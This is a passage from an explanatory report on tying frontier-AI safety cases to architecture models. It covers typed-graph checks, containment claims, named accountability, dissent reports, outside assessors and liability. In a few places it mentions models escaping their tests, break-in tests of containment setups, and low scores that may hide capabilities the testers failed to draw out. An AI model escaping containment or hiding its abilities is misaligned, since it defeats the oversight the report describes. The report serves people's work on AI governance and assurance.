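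| Training runs | Projects Processes | Which data, graders and starting model went into the run, and what came out? | Good |
| Checkpoints (saved versions of a model) | Resources Roadmap | Which version is the claim about, and what replaced it? | Good |
| Use of one model to train another | Actual Resources Connectivity | Which other models might have picked up a fault? | Good, if staff record each use |
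| Evaluations | Parameters: Measurements | Did the result stay within the limit? | Partial: test conditions need extra fields |
| Abilities found by testing | Strategic views, in name | What could this model help someone do? | Poor: there is no design to record |
| Safeguards | Security Traceability | Which risk does this safeguard reduce, and who owns the risk? | Partial: the definition of risk centres on the organisation |
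| Computing clusters | Resources Structure and Security Structure | What can a model on this cluster reach? | Good |
| Staff roles | Actual Resources Structure | Who held this post on the day of the decision? | Good |
| Release decisions | Projects Roadmap | When did the model move to staff use or to the public? | Partial: a milestone has a date but no reasons |
| Monitoring | Resources States and Resources Sequences | What happens if nobody answers an alert? | Good for the planned response only |

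Checkpoints fit well because UAF already handles equipment that goes through many versions. OMG's model can record that one version succeeded another, and the milestones at which the organisation released or withdrew each one. The links between people and posts also have start and end dates, so an investigator in October could look up who was responsible for a cluster in June.

Distinguishing a type of resource from an actual resource also helps. A developer may run the same checkpoint on several clusters, with different safeguards around each copy. The claim "this version scored below the limit on the weapons test" is about the checkpoint, while "the output filter is on" is about one running copy. A record that treated both as facts about "the model" could lead to mistakes whenever the developer moved a copy.

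Evaluations are harder to fit into these views. OMG labels a measurement as required, estimated or actual, so a developer could record the limit alongside the score. But a score means little without the test conditions, such as whether the model had internet access and whether its safeguards were on. UAF's ready-made environment categories include terrain, weather and light, which suit a vehicle, so the developer would have to add its own for conditions like these.

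The three labels also can't distinguish a model that lacks a capability from one whose capability the testers failed to draw out, because both get the same low score. The difference matters a great deal to a safety case, so the developer would have to record separately how hard the testers tried.

UAF's security views can link a risk to its owner, the measures against it and whatever it affects, which covers most of a hazard log. However, OMG defines a risk as a danger to things such as assets, processes, capabilities and the enterprise's goals. That definition suits the theft of a model better than a stranger's use of the model to make a weapon, where the people harmed may have no connection with the company. A developer could list "nobody outside the company comes to harm" as one of its goals and attach the risk to that. This workaround is acceptable, but someone has to think of it. A team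 that filled in the standard examples could list threats to the business and leave out the public.

UAF needs a different kind of addition to describe release decisions. Its milestones can mark when something enters service, when the organisation deploys it and when people stop using it. A safety reviewer also wants to know who decided to release the model, what they had read, and whether anyone objected. UAF does record an approving authority, but that authority approves the architecture description, not the model.

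None of the rows covers safety arguments, so the claims themselves would need a model of their own with links into these views.

### Capabilities that nobody specified

The worst mismatch is over "capability", a word both fields use constantly. AI researchers use it to mean what a model turns out to be able to do. In UAF, a capability is an enterprise's "ability to Achieve a desired effect", together with the means of achieving it and specified measures. The strategic views therefore show which capabilities the organisation needs, how these depend on each other, and when it plans to achieve them.

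For example, an air force that wants to refuel aircraft at night can state the effect it wants, set a required rate and plan the purchase of tankers. If the tankers cannot meet that rate, the views show a gap between the requirement and the equipment.

A frontier developer often works in the opposite order, as Lee and colleagues noted. If tests show that a new model can find serious flaws in other people's software, the company may wish the model didn't have that ability. The company then has no desired effect to enter in the strategic views and no planned date to compare with the result.

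OMG describes one kind of capability, which belongs to a resource, as an "ability, aptitude, or fitness" in performing a function. A developer could therefore list skill at finding flaws as a capability of the model. But the entry would only repeat the test result, and readers might assume the list of capabilities is complete when it contains only those that somebody thought to test.

It would be safer to store the result as a measurement, and the harm it makes possible as a risk. The developer could then keep the strategic views for abilities that it does plan, such as pausing every affected run or tracing a bad grader through several generations of models. These are capabilities in UAF's sense because the developer knows what effect it wants, can set a time limit, and can rehearse the procedure to see whether it works. Behaviour that arises only when many agents interact is harder to place,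 because it may not appear in any view.

### Published attempts to apply architecture to AI

The closest recent work is aimed at companies that use AI. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a business could connect AI agents to its existing software. A reference architecture is a ready-made outline for one class of system, so it is more specific than an architecture framework. The paper does not build on UAF, TOGAF or Zachman.

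Yu and colleagues drew 77 relevant points from 11 research papers, industry guides and technical specifications, and merged them into 44 capabilities. They divided these among ten responsibilities, including access control, coordination of the agent, access to the AI model, company knowledge, use of tools, and evaluation. Four rules keep related responsibilities apart. One is that the part of the system that decides to request an action can't also authorise it.

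To try this out, they built an agent that calculates the carbon intensity of a share portfolio and checks proposed trades against a fund's limits. A language model chose each next step, while conventional software did the calculations and enforced the rules. The team asked the agent seven questions three times each, and each answer took 5 to 41 exchanges between components. In a portfolio of four semiconductor companies, one company's revenue figure was missing, so the agent gave a result for the 80 per cent of the portfolio that had data and named the company it had left out.

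The test of authority is more relevant to a safety case. When a trade broke the fund's limits, the software held it until a second person approved an override. It rejected approval from the portfolio manager, who had no right to approve overrides, and from the person who had submitted the trade, even when that person did have the right. It accepted a compliance officer's approval. A frontier developer could apply the same separation to training, so that a researcher who requests internet access for a run can't also approve the request.

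Yu and colleagues acknowledge limits to this evidence. The agent is a research prototype that recorded trades without executing them. They designed it around their own boundaries, so the tests show that software can enforce those boundaries, but they don't show that other boundaries would work less well. The components labeled their records with a shared identifier, but the prototype had no service to combine records across many runs. A developer would need such a service to notice that a safeguard was slowly getting worse.

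The architecture starts with an existing AI model. The prototype used a language model hosted elsewhere, and none of the ten responsibilities covers pretraining a frontier model or keeping its checkpoints. The same is broadly true of the work the paper reviews, including guidance from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google Cloud. Google trains frontier models itself, but its cloud guidance is for building applications with agents. An earlier design for individual agents, which Yu and colleagues compare with their own, comes a little closer to a safety record because it includes a "black box recorder" and an inventory of where each model and tool came from.

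Frontier developers use their own models, so this work could still help them with part of the problem. Once staff have an agent that can reach the company's messages and source code, the developer faces much the same questions about access and approval as any other business. The training runs that produced the agent would need a separate description.

No frontier developer appears to have published a safety case built on UAF, DoDAF, TOGAF or Zachman's grid. Some may use these frameworks internally for their offices, data centres or government contracts without saying so. A company that wanted to describe frontier training in UAF would currently have no public example to copy, and would have to decide for itself how to record test conditions, discovered abilities and harm to outsiders.

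## How can a safety argument be tied to an architecture model?

Engineers in other fields have tried two ways to connect a safety argument to an architecture model. Some keep the argument and the architecture in separate models and link them, while others draw the argument in the architecture language. One published standard also combines architecture work and safety-argument work in a single process.

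### The Open Group's standard

In August 2013 The Open Group, the consortium behind TOGAF, published the Dependability through Assuredness (O-DA) standard. According to The Open Group's *Standard Outlines Criteria for Mitigating Risk* (2013), architects following O-DA use the architecture process to model what a system depends on, build assurance cases for it, and get the parties to agree who is accountable if it fails.

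O-DA has two cycles. The Change Accommodation Cycle starts when something around the system changes, such as an objective, a regulation or a business partner. Architects then update the architecture, the assurance case and the agreement on accountability. The Failure Response Cycle starts with an anomaly or a failure, after which staff look for the cause and try to prevent a repeat. At an AI developer, a new training method would start the Change Accommodation Cycle. A breach of containment would start the Failure Response Cycle, and probably the Change Accommodation Cycle too, because the repair changes the system.

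The Open Group's *Dependability through Assuredness™ (O-DA) Framework* defines "assuredness" as agreement among a system's stakeholders that there is enough evidence it meets the chosen requirements. The Open Group accepts that an assured system isn't necessarily fully dependable, since stakeholders can agree and still be wrong.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Open systems dependability* (2018) contains similar ideas. It covers systems whose boundaries, functions and structure change over time, which fairly describes a frontier model whose tools and safeguards keep changing. The standard sets out processes for building consensus, achieving accountability, responding to failure and accommodating change. It includes an assurance case template with an argument for each process, and applies the approach to a smart electricity grid.

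Most of what is known about O-DA's uptake comes from its promoters, and it is not encouraging. In The Open Group's *O-DA 1.0 to 2.0*, the Japanese group working on a new version writes that promotion of version 1.0 "was not enough". The group blames version 1.0's use of an outside party to verify the design in a separate batch, which it says doubled the cost of verification and hurt morale. It planned to replace this with twelve checkpoints spread across TOGAF's development cycle. The Open Group's undated *O-DA* page lists version 1.0 as the only official release.

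The promoters name one company that used O-DA, the Japanese software company Saison Information Systems. The Open Group's *O-DA Version Up Project* describes how a manager there used customer support records to review a product before its formal pre-release review. In another project, two reviewers spent a total of 24 hours on the architecture documents for a conversion of old software to Java. The promoters report that both reviews caught more errors early. These were trials of early design review, so they don't show whether an assurance case stays up to date with an architecture. The complaint about batches is more useful to a frontier developer, because a separate check at the end would soon be out of date. The designs below try to avoid that by having software do some of the checking during development.

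### Two models with links between them

In an ordinary GSN diagram, an evidence box names a document that the reader then has to find. OMG's Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) turns that name into a link that software can follow. A metamodel lists the types of item and link that a model may contain. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains that SACM has separate packages for the argument, its terminology and "artifacts", which include outside files such as a test report or a design model. The evidence box cites an artifact entry, which can record the file's type and location, along with a rule to run on its contents.

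Software can also generate part of the argument from a design. *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design* (Hawkins, Habli and colleagues, 2015) starts from an argument pattern with blanks. One claim in the pattern is that "trusted software component X" enforces its local policy. A separate *weaving model* records which type of design element fills each blank. A program looks up the type for each blank, reads the elements of that type from the design, and writes as many claims as the design requires.

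Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a device that takes readable messages from a "red" network and sends them out encrypted on a "black" one. The addresses must stay readable on the black network, so a bypass component carries them around the encryption. The security policy therefore depends on one component encrypting everything it sends and on the bypass letting through only valid address headers. They described the device in AADL, an architecture language for hardware and software, and their program generated the top levels of the security argument from that description. Where a design lacks the necessary information, the program leaves a blank so an analyst can see what is missing.

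This helps with what Hawkins and colleagues call "cartoon arguments", which follow a stock pattern but contain too little about the actual system. A frontier developer could connect a blank for "grader" to its register of graders. Each time the program ran, it would then add a claim for any new grader, which someone would have to support. But a filled blank only shows that a component exists in the design, so someone still has to show that the bypass rejects invalid headers. The study showed that the method was feasible but did not measure its accuracy or the time it saved.

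*A Method to Formally Evaluate Safety Case Arguments against a System Architecture* (Björnander, Land and colleagues) uses AADL to test claims that people had already written. Its example is a car airbag system with three pressure sensors, a control unit and four inflators. One claim is that an airbag inflates within 50 milliseconds of a sensor detecting a collision. The tool adds up the reaction times of the components along each path from a sensor to an inflator and compares the longest total with the limit. Another claim is that all the software follows MISRA-C, a set of rules for writing safer code. For this claim, the tool confirms that every component on those paths is marked "true" for compliance.

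Both claims passed, but the tool didn't verify the entries in the model. Björnander and colleagues point out that some MISRA-C rules need human judgement, and that a reaction time may come from tests under particular conditions. The tool also couldn't detect when an argument referred to a component that someone had recently removed. The paper itself has a small linking error, as the labels of the two claims are swapped between its text and its code. If the timing check had failed, the tool's output would have sent a reader to the claim about coding rules.

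ACCESS, the method of Wei and colleagues, covers more of a system's life. Its seven steps are to plan the assurance case, create it, refine it, verify the engineering files behind it, evaluate the whole case, make parts of it depend on live data, and keep evaluating those parts while the system runs. The team applied the method to an underwater vehicle that does maintenance in an enclosed pond, where it might hit something or splash people nearby. A component between the operator and the autopilot slows the vehicle near obstacles and steers it away if a collision is likely. One claim in the case is that this component will advise the autopilot to slow to 0.1 metres per second when a fixed obstacle is close.

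The team's software, ACME, ran several kinds of check from within the assurance case:

- It searched the model of the component's behaviour for the transitions into a cautious mode, and for the conditions that trigger them.
- It sent a proof that the component can't get stuck to Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. When the proof failed, ACME marked the evidence box that relied on it.
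- It read a spreadsheet of electronic faults and calculated what share of the failure rate in safety-related parts would not by itself defeat the safety goal. The target was 90 per cent, and the rows that the paper prints work out at about 93.
- Every 50 milliseconds, it tested whether the readings about obstacles were within a permitted range, such as a depth of no more than ten metres.

The live check ran only in simulation. It is also a weak test, because a sensor stuck at four metres would pass.

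Wei and colleagues also timed three engineers with similar expertise as they applied the method to two subsystems, the vehicle's power supply and the navigation unit of a search-and-rescue robot.

| Engineer's tools | Power supply (minutes) | Navigation unit (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Text documents | 505 | 1,143 |
| General modelling software | 262 | 502 |
| ACME | 87 | 105 |

The difference is large, even though the engineer with text documents skipped the last two steps. For the power supply, verifying the files and evaluating the case took 380 minutes by hand and four with ACME. Only one engineer used each set of tools, so some of the difference may come from the engineers themselves. The times also don't measure how convincing each engineer's argument was.

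ACME evaluated the team's largest real collection, 5,689 elements, in 4.1 seconds. It began to have difficulty with 5.7 million elements, and a collection of 569 million exceeded its memory. A frontier developer's logs of agent activity could be very large, so its architecture model should point to the logs instead of containing them. A more practical limitation is that ACME finds a broken claim only when it runs an evaluation. Wei and colleagues plan to connect it to version control, so that a change to a file can prompt the software to find the affected claims.

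### One model for both

ArchiMate, The Open Group's language for drawing enterprise architectures, already has elements for the motives behind a design. At Nagoya University, Qiang Zhi worked with Shuichiro Yamamoto, one of the leaders of the planned O-DA revision, on using these elements for safety and security arguments. Zhi, in *A Study on Dependability Assurance in System Modeling*, matches them as follows, with a cloud storage service as the example:

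| Part of the argument | ArchiMate element | Cloud storage example |
|---|---|---|
| Property to protect (top claim) | Driver | Confidentiality |
| Risk | Assessment | Someone tampers with a search keyword |
| Countermeasure (smaller claim) | Goal | Make tampering harder |
| Evidence | Requirement | A hash check, which detects altered data |

Another link connects the requirement to the function that carries it out, so a reader can trace a threat to the relevant software in one diagram. Zhi also diagrammed what the parties in a system need from each other. In a digital signature process, for example, the sender needs a reliable key from the key generator, and the receiver needs a dependable signature from the sender. A frontier developer could use the same kind of diagram to record that its training team relies on its security team for containment.

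The cloud storage argument took 27 boxes in ArchiMate and 48 in D-Case, a notation derived from GSN. The ArchiMate version is shorter because it omits twelve boxes of context and ten that explained how a claim divides into smaller ones, so it loses part of the argument. The last row of the table also lacks evidence, because a hash check is a safeguard and its presence in the design does not show that it works. A developer using this method would need to add test results.

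Zhi describes no automatic checks for this example, but ran a small experiment. Six students in two groups answered questions about a healthcare device and a smart house, such as which function provides the evidence against a given threat. Each group used the single diagram for one system and separate diagrams for the other. The students were faster and more often correct with the single diagram. Zhi acknowledges that six people are too few to generalise from. The experiment also did not measure the quality of the arguments or the effort of writing them. The thesis reports that an earlier method for generating exhaustive assurance cases never became popular with Japanese engineers, who preferred smaller cases about particular parts of a system.

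At the German Aerospace Center, Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak (2024), in *A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering*, put the design, the hazard analysis and a GSN argument into one SysML model. For the hazard analysis they used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. Their example is a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. The analyst works down a chain:

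1. A loss to prevent, such as the loss of the aircraft in a collision.
2. A hazard that could lead to it.
3. A command that one part of the system gives another, here the warning to the pilot.
4. A way in which the command could be unsafe, such as no warning on a collision course.
5. A scenario that explains how this could happen. The designers may have assumed that pilots react faster than they do, or the pilot may have selected the wrong mode.
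6. A remedy, such as showing the pilot which mode the system is in.

A program then follows this chain and creates matching levels of the safety case, linked to the analysis. If one remedy covers several scenarios, the program reuses the claim for that remedy instead of copying it. At each level, it also adds the assumptions, such as "we have found all the unsafe commands", and an activity to justify each one, such as a review by colleagues.

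Six automatic checks look for assumptions with no justification, justifying activities that nobody has carried out, claims that refer to nothing in the model, context boxes that refer to nothing, claims that still need support, and items with no links. In the demonstration, the engineers had accepted the planned justification for twelve assumptions but carried out only eight of the activities, so the software could show which parts of the argument still depended on unfinished activities. The example is simplified and deliberately incomplete, and Ahlbrecht and colleagues did not compare their method with another.

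The approach of Ahlbrecht and colleagues comes closest to what Feakins and colleagues want, because the safety case is developed from a hazard analysis. A frontier developer might still find it easier to keep separate models and link them. Its evidence is likely to be spread across code repositories, experiment logs and monitoring software, and researchers have little reason to move all that into SysML. Their program also relies on one modelling tool's programming interface. The developer could use Ahlbrecht and colleagues' method of hazard analysis and store the results in an architecture model with SACM-style links to the argument.

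### The join as a graph

Whether the developer keeps one model or two, the result is a *typed graph*, which has three parts:

- V, the set of items. Each item has a type, such as claim, evidence, hazard, safeguard or containment setup.
- E, the set of links. Each link is a triple (u, r, v), where u and v are items and r is the type of link between them.
- S, the set of permitted combinations. A link (u, r, v) may be in E only if (type of u, r, type of v) is in S. This rule would stop someone from using a hazard as evidence for a claim.

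Some items in V belong to the argument and the rest to the architecture. A trace link between the two models is a link with one end in each group. The same checks work whether the groups are stored separately, as in linked models, or together, as in a single model. The weaving model maps a blank in the argument to the type of architecture item that should fill it, and the program uses this mapping to create the individual items and links.

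Three useful checks need only four types of link. *Supported by* runs from a claim or a reasoning step to whatever supports it. *About* runs from evidence to each thing it tested or relied on. *Replaced by* runs from an old item to its successor, and *reduces* runs from a safeguard to a hazard. A fifth type could link each claim to the person accountable for it.

**A claim without evidence.** Claim c fails this check if any branch of "supported by" links below it ends at something other than evidence. A claim with nothing beneath it also fails. GSN forbids loops, so every branch must end.

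Evidence e fails if it is about an item that has been replaced, meaning that E contains both (e, about, x) and (x, replaced by, y) for some items x and y. The software then follows the "supported by" links upwards from e and lists every claim that relies on e.

**A hazard without a safeguard.** A hazard h fails this check if no safeguard s has a link (s, reduces, h). A safeguard can exist without working, so the developer should also write a claim that each safeguard is effective, and that claim must then pass the check for evidence.

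Suppose a developer claims that a model in training can't reach the internet, and cites a break-in test of the third version of the containment setup as evidence. Engineers then install a fourth version and record that it replaces the third. The check for superseded items now returns both the test and the claim. Even if the new barriers are better, someone has to repeat the test or explain why the old result still applies. A new version of the model would have the same effect on evidence about the old one.

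This works only if people mark old items as replaced and never delete them. If an engineer deleted the third version, the test would point to nothing, the situation the airbag tool couldn't detect.

### Why a complete record can hold a bad argument

The fire-escape argument for the block of flats passes the check for evidence because its only branch ends at the drill record. However, it has no claim about how long the stairs stay clear. The software would have found the gap if the author had included that claim without support, but it can't detect that the claim is missing.

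The three checks use only the types of the items and the links between them. A graph would still pass if someone replaced the drill record with an unrelated document and left its type as "evidence". Passing shows only that every claim leads to something a person labelled as evidence, that nobody has recorded a replacement for anything the evidence is about, and that every listed hazard has a listed safeguard. For the argument to be sound, its premises must also be true and its conclusion must follow from them.

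When the check on hazards fails, a developer can fix the failure by adding a safeguard or by deleting the hazard from the model. Reviewers would therefore need to see which hazards were removed and why.

Rules that check a file's contents, like those in ACCESS, can catch more errors. A rule could reject a lunch menu submitted as evidence of evacuation time, because the menu contains no such time. But these rules still only compare records with each other, so a timing claim will pass if an engineer enters 5 milliseconds for an airbag sensor that really takes 60.

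Formal logic can also reduce the work of checking a safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues cite the computer scientist John Rushby, who separates doubt about an argument's logic from doubt about how well people understand the system and its surroundings. If the argument is translated into formal logic, software can remove the first kind of doubt, but experts still have to judge the second. The second kind is large for a frontier model because it includes doubt about whether a low score on a dangerous-capability test means the model lacks the capability.

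Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that automation may create false confidence, particularly in large safety cases, where people depend on it most. A team under pressure could attach any available document to an unsupported claim to clear the warning. Reviewers should therefore follow up the claims that failed and also read a sample of the evidence behind those that passed.

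## Can a framework make named people answerable for safety claims?

When a check shows that a claim's evidence is out of date, somebody has to decide what to do. A typed graph can store that person's name beside the claim, and O-DA already calls for the parties to agree on who is accountable if a system fails. The name is useful only if everyone agrees what the person must do and the person is in a position to do it.

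### Doing the work, being accountable and being liable

In the block of flats, a caretaker runs the March evacuation drill and writes down the times. The building manager tells the fire inspector that residents can get out. She is accountable for that claim, so she has to explain herself if the inspector doubts it. The company that owns the block is liable, which means a court may order it to pay damages if people die in a fire.

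A rota or contract settles who does the work, but accountability also needs someone entitled to ask questions. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed research on accountability for applications built on large language models, and found that most studies that define the term follow the scholar Mark Bovens. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, publishing a safety report doesn't by itself make a company accountable for it, because most readers can't make the company answer questions.

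A record of accountability should therefore name the forum as well as the owner. At a frontier developer, the forum might be a board committee for one claim and a regulator for another. Liability is different because a court decides it after the event, and the court may find against the company no matter whom the company's own chart names.

### Posts, matrices and arguments

UAF's personnel views describe posts, and its actual resources views record who holds them. A developer can therefore assign a duty to a post, so that the duty survives a resignation, and still look up who held the post on a given day. But the developer would have to add the link from each safety claim to its owner.

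Many companies use something simpler, a *responsibility matrix*, which is a table with tasks down the side and people or posts across the top. The usual version is called RACI, after the letters in its cells: R for the people responsible for doing the task, A for the one accountable for it, C for those consulted and I for those informed. A row can have several Rs but should have only one A.

RACI has no letter for someone who has the authority to stop a training run. Its C, for "consulted", covers both a reviewer who must approve the work and a colleague whose advice the team can ignore. A more serious problem is that each row of a RACI chart is a task, so a manager may be accountable for getting a break-in test done on time while nobody is accountable for the claim that the model can't reach the internet.

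Yamamoto and Matsuno (2012), in *A Consideration on Introducing Responsibility Attributes to Dependability Case*, proposed two ways to show responsibility within a "dependability case", their umbrella term for safety cases and similar documents. They complained that a reader of such a case could see each claim but not who was responsible for it. One remedy is to write the responsible party's name in every box, which needs no new symbols but makes it hard to see all of one party's claims together. The other is to draw a border around everything that belongs to one party, which requires extending the notation but shows how the parties depend on each other. With a stored model, a developer wouldn't have to choose, since software could draw either version from the same links.

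Yamamoto and Matsuno use a railway as their example. The operations headquarters claims that trains run safely, and passes parts of that claim to its transport, facilities and safety oversight departments. They treat each handover as a claim that needs its own evidence. The headquarters must show that the duties are appropriate, that the handover has consent, and that there is written confirmation. The handover must also follow the organisation's real lines of authority. An architecture model contains those lines, so software could look for duties that one department has passed to another it does not control.

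If something fails, an investigator starts from the part of the argument that covers it and looks up who is responsible. They then follow the argument up to that party's highest claim, identify who delegated it, and repeat the process for the delegator. The resulting list shows who must explain what.

The owners in the railway example are departments, though, and a department is hard to question. A developer would need to extend each chain to a person. Yamamoto and Matsuno had also not yet measured how much effort either method takes or whether it leads to better explanations.

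### One safeguard, four people

Take the claim that a model in training can't reach the internet. After engineers install the fourth version of the containment setup, the developer's record might look like this:

| Person | What the person does | Link in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, a security engineer | Tries to break out of the fourth version and writes up the result | Ruth *produced* the test report |
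| Tom, head of research infrastructure | Answers to the board's safety committee for the claim | Tom is *accountable for* the claim |
| Ines, a security engineer on another team | Decides whether the report supports the claim | Ines *approved* the report |
| Karl, the head of safety | Halts the run if he finds the claim unconvincing | Karl *may stop* the run |

Tom did none of the testing, which he can delegate to Ruth. His job is to know what the claim depends on, to notice when it no longer holds, and, if the model gets out, to explain what went wrong, which he can't delegate.

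With these links in place, software can run two more checks on the graph.

The software checks that each claim has exactly one accountable person. For each claim c, it counts the people p with a link (p, accountable for, c) in the graph. If there are none, nobody has to answer for the claim, and if there are two, each may assume that the other is watching it. The software should count only people still in post, so that if Tom leaves in November, his claims fail the check until somebody takes them over.

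**Self-approved evidence.** An item of evidence e fails if the graph contains both (p, produced, e) and (p, approved, e) for the same person p. Ruth's report would fail if she had approved it herself. It is even better to block the approval when she attempts it, as Yu and colleagues' prototype did with share trades.

A company can pass both checks without much real accountability. It could enter one vice-president in every empty owner field, who would be accountable for thousands of claims but know little about most of them. A count of claims per owner would expose this. Ines would pass the second check even if she and Ruth had the same manager, and that manager wanted the run to start on Monday. Software could use UAF's reporting lines to identify the shared manager, but not to find out what he wants.

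### OpenAI's dissent reports, vetoes and performance reviews

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines give several of these jobs to particular people. Once a safety case is finished, another member of staff looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond. The safety case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

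A developer could store each objection as an item in the graph, linked to the disputed claim and the team's reply. Reviewers could then list the objections that have no reply, but they would still have to judge whether the existing replies were adequate.

Individual vetoes are much stricter than a majority vote. Suppose each of three reviewers has an even chance of spotting a serious flaw, independently of the others. With vetoes, the flawed run goes ahead only if all three miss the flaw, which happens one time in eight, compared with half the time under a majority vote. In practice the advantage is probably smaller, because the reviewers all read the same safety case and dissent report and are likely to miss the same flaws.

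The senior leaders in charge of a run, such as the head of research, must also answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews, to give training teams a reason to push safety work forward. In Bovens's terms, the performance review supplies a forum and a consequence, both inside the company. Penalising leaders for hiding incidents would give them a reason to record every one, but taking away their bonus over each incident would give them a reason to record fewer.

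Under these rules, the head of research is accountable for the safety case and may also be one of its reviewers. The vetoes limit the harm from this conflict of interest, because a reviewer who wants the run to start can't approve it alone.

### What a name on a chart leaves out

Months before OpenAI's models escaped their tests, two employees emailed top executives to warn them about security. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives said that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. A responsibility matrix would have changed little, because the employees had no power to act and had already warned the executives who did. Under the September guidelines, an employee with the same worry could file a dissent report and the training team would have to reply,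 but stopping the run would still take a veto from one of the senior leaders.

The person who writes the dissent report also works for the company. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the way OpenAI handled and communicated the dismissals has left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and the three acknowledge that other accounts are circulating. If they are right about the fear, dissent reports will probably become more polite and less useful, and querying an architecture model would not reveal the change.

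Outside assessors don't rely on the developer for their careers in the same way, though they do rely on it for access. On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would become "embedded assessors" of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover a secure on-site environment, disputes, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication. OpenAI had already set out the areas it wanted outsiders to examine. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could use, but harder to justify when the finding is that a published claim lacks good evidence.

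The programme is more restricted than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outsiders in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

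OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models.

Access to staff matters even if the assessors can search a complete architecture model. Trace links lead only to what someone has recorded, and Von Arx argues for interviews because employees tell assessors what they are missing. In the block of flats, an inspector could follow every link in the argument and never learn that smoke fills the stairs in three minutes, but a resident might mention it.

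### When the evidence is secret

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an unusually deep look inside another frontier developer. Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

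Anthropic staff can follow a link from METR's conclusion to the underlying data and question it, but for everyone else the link leads to a table row marking a redaction. Outsiders can't repeat the reasoning, so they have to decide whether to trust METR. This matters more than it would for a simple measurement, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Other experts might have read it differently.

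The secrecy may be justified, because if the details would help competitors go faster, publishing them could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. A developer could still give outsiders a restricted view of its architecture model, in which a secret item keeps its type, its date and the names of the people who have read it. This would be a searchable version of METR's table. The developer should also record who may open each item, because a reviewer's approval of a claim means little if the reviewer couldn't see the evidence.

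An outsider with access can question a company's claims as well as vouch for them. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have had little basis for telling Anthropic this.

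### Using liability to reward good records

Tom might lose his bonus or his job if his claim proves false, but his employer would probably pay any damages a court awarded. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes using that liability to improve the employer's records.

Kierans and colleagues start from American negligence law, where courts consider what is customary but can still find a customary practice unreasonable. In 1932 a court held that a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, although tugs commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Kierans and colleagues argue that, by the same reasoning, a voluntary standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology may already carry weight in court. A developer that ignored it could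 have trouble defending itself on the grounds that its rivals ignored it too.

Kierans and colleagues propose that developers document how they make safety decisions, including which risks they traded off and why. A federal body would certify the practice, and certified developers would get a limit on their liability. The proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps an American nuclear operator's liability at the most insurance the industry can get. Developers would know the most they could have to pay, and the government could see their records. Kierans and colleagues accept that the cap would not limit the harm itself, so victims or taxpayers would bear the rest after a catastrophe.

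Company lawyers will see an obvious drawback in a hazard log that shows the company knew about a weakness and accepted it, because the log would be very useful to the other side in court. Kierans and colleagues respond by citing Decker and Rauhut's research on nuclear security, which drew on work with judges, attorneys and insurers and found that thorough governance documentation can greatly reduce liability. That is encouraging, but nuclear operators have had decades to settle what good documentation contains. Until AI has comparable standards, a cautious legal department might well prefer to write less down, and the cap is the part of the proposal most likely to change its mind.

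An organisation can also keep good paperwork and still exercise bad judgement. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance procedures. The industry could have kept an architecture model in order just as easily.

### Whether review changes anything

Chaturvedi and colleagues call this kind of approval "ceremonial" review, a formal sign-off, and contrast it with "substantive" review, in which someone questions the evidence and the reasoning. The research they surveyed contains repeated warnings that reviewers come to give only ceremonial review when they are overloaded or when the material reads fluently enough. A governance committee can also meet regularly without any record of having changed a decision.

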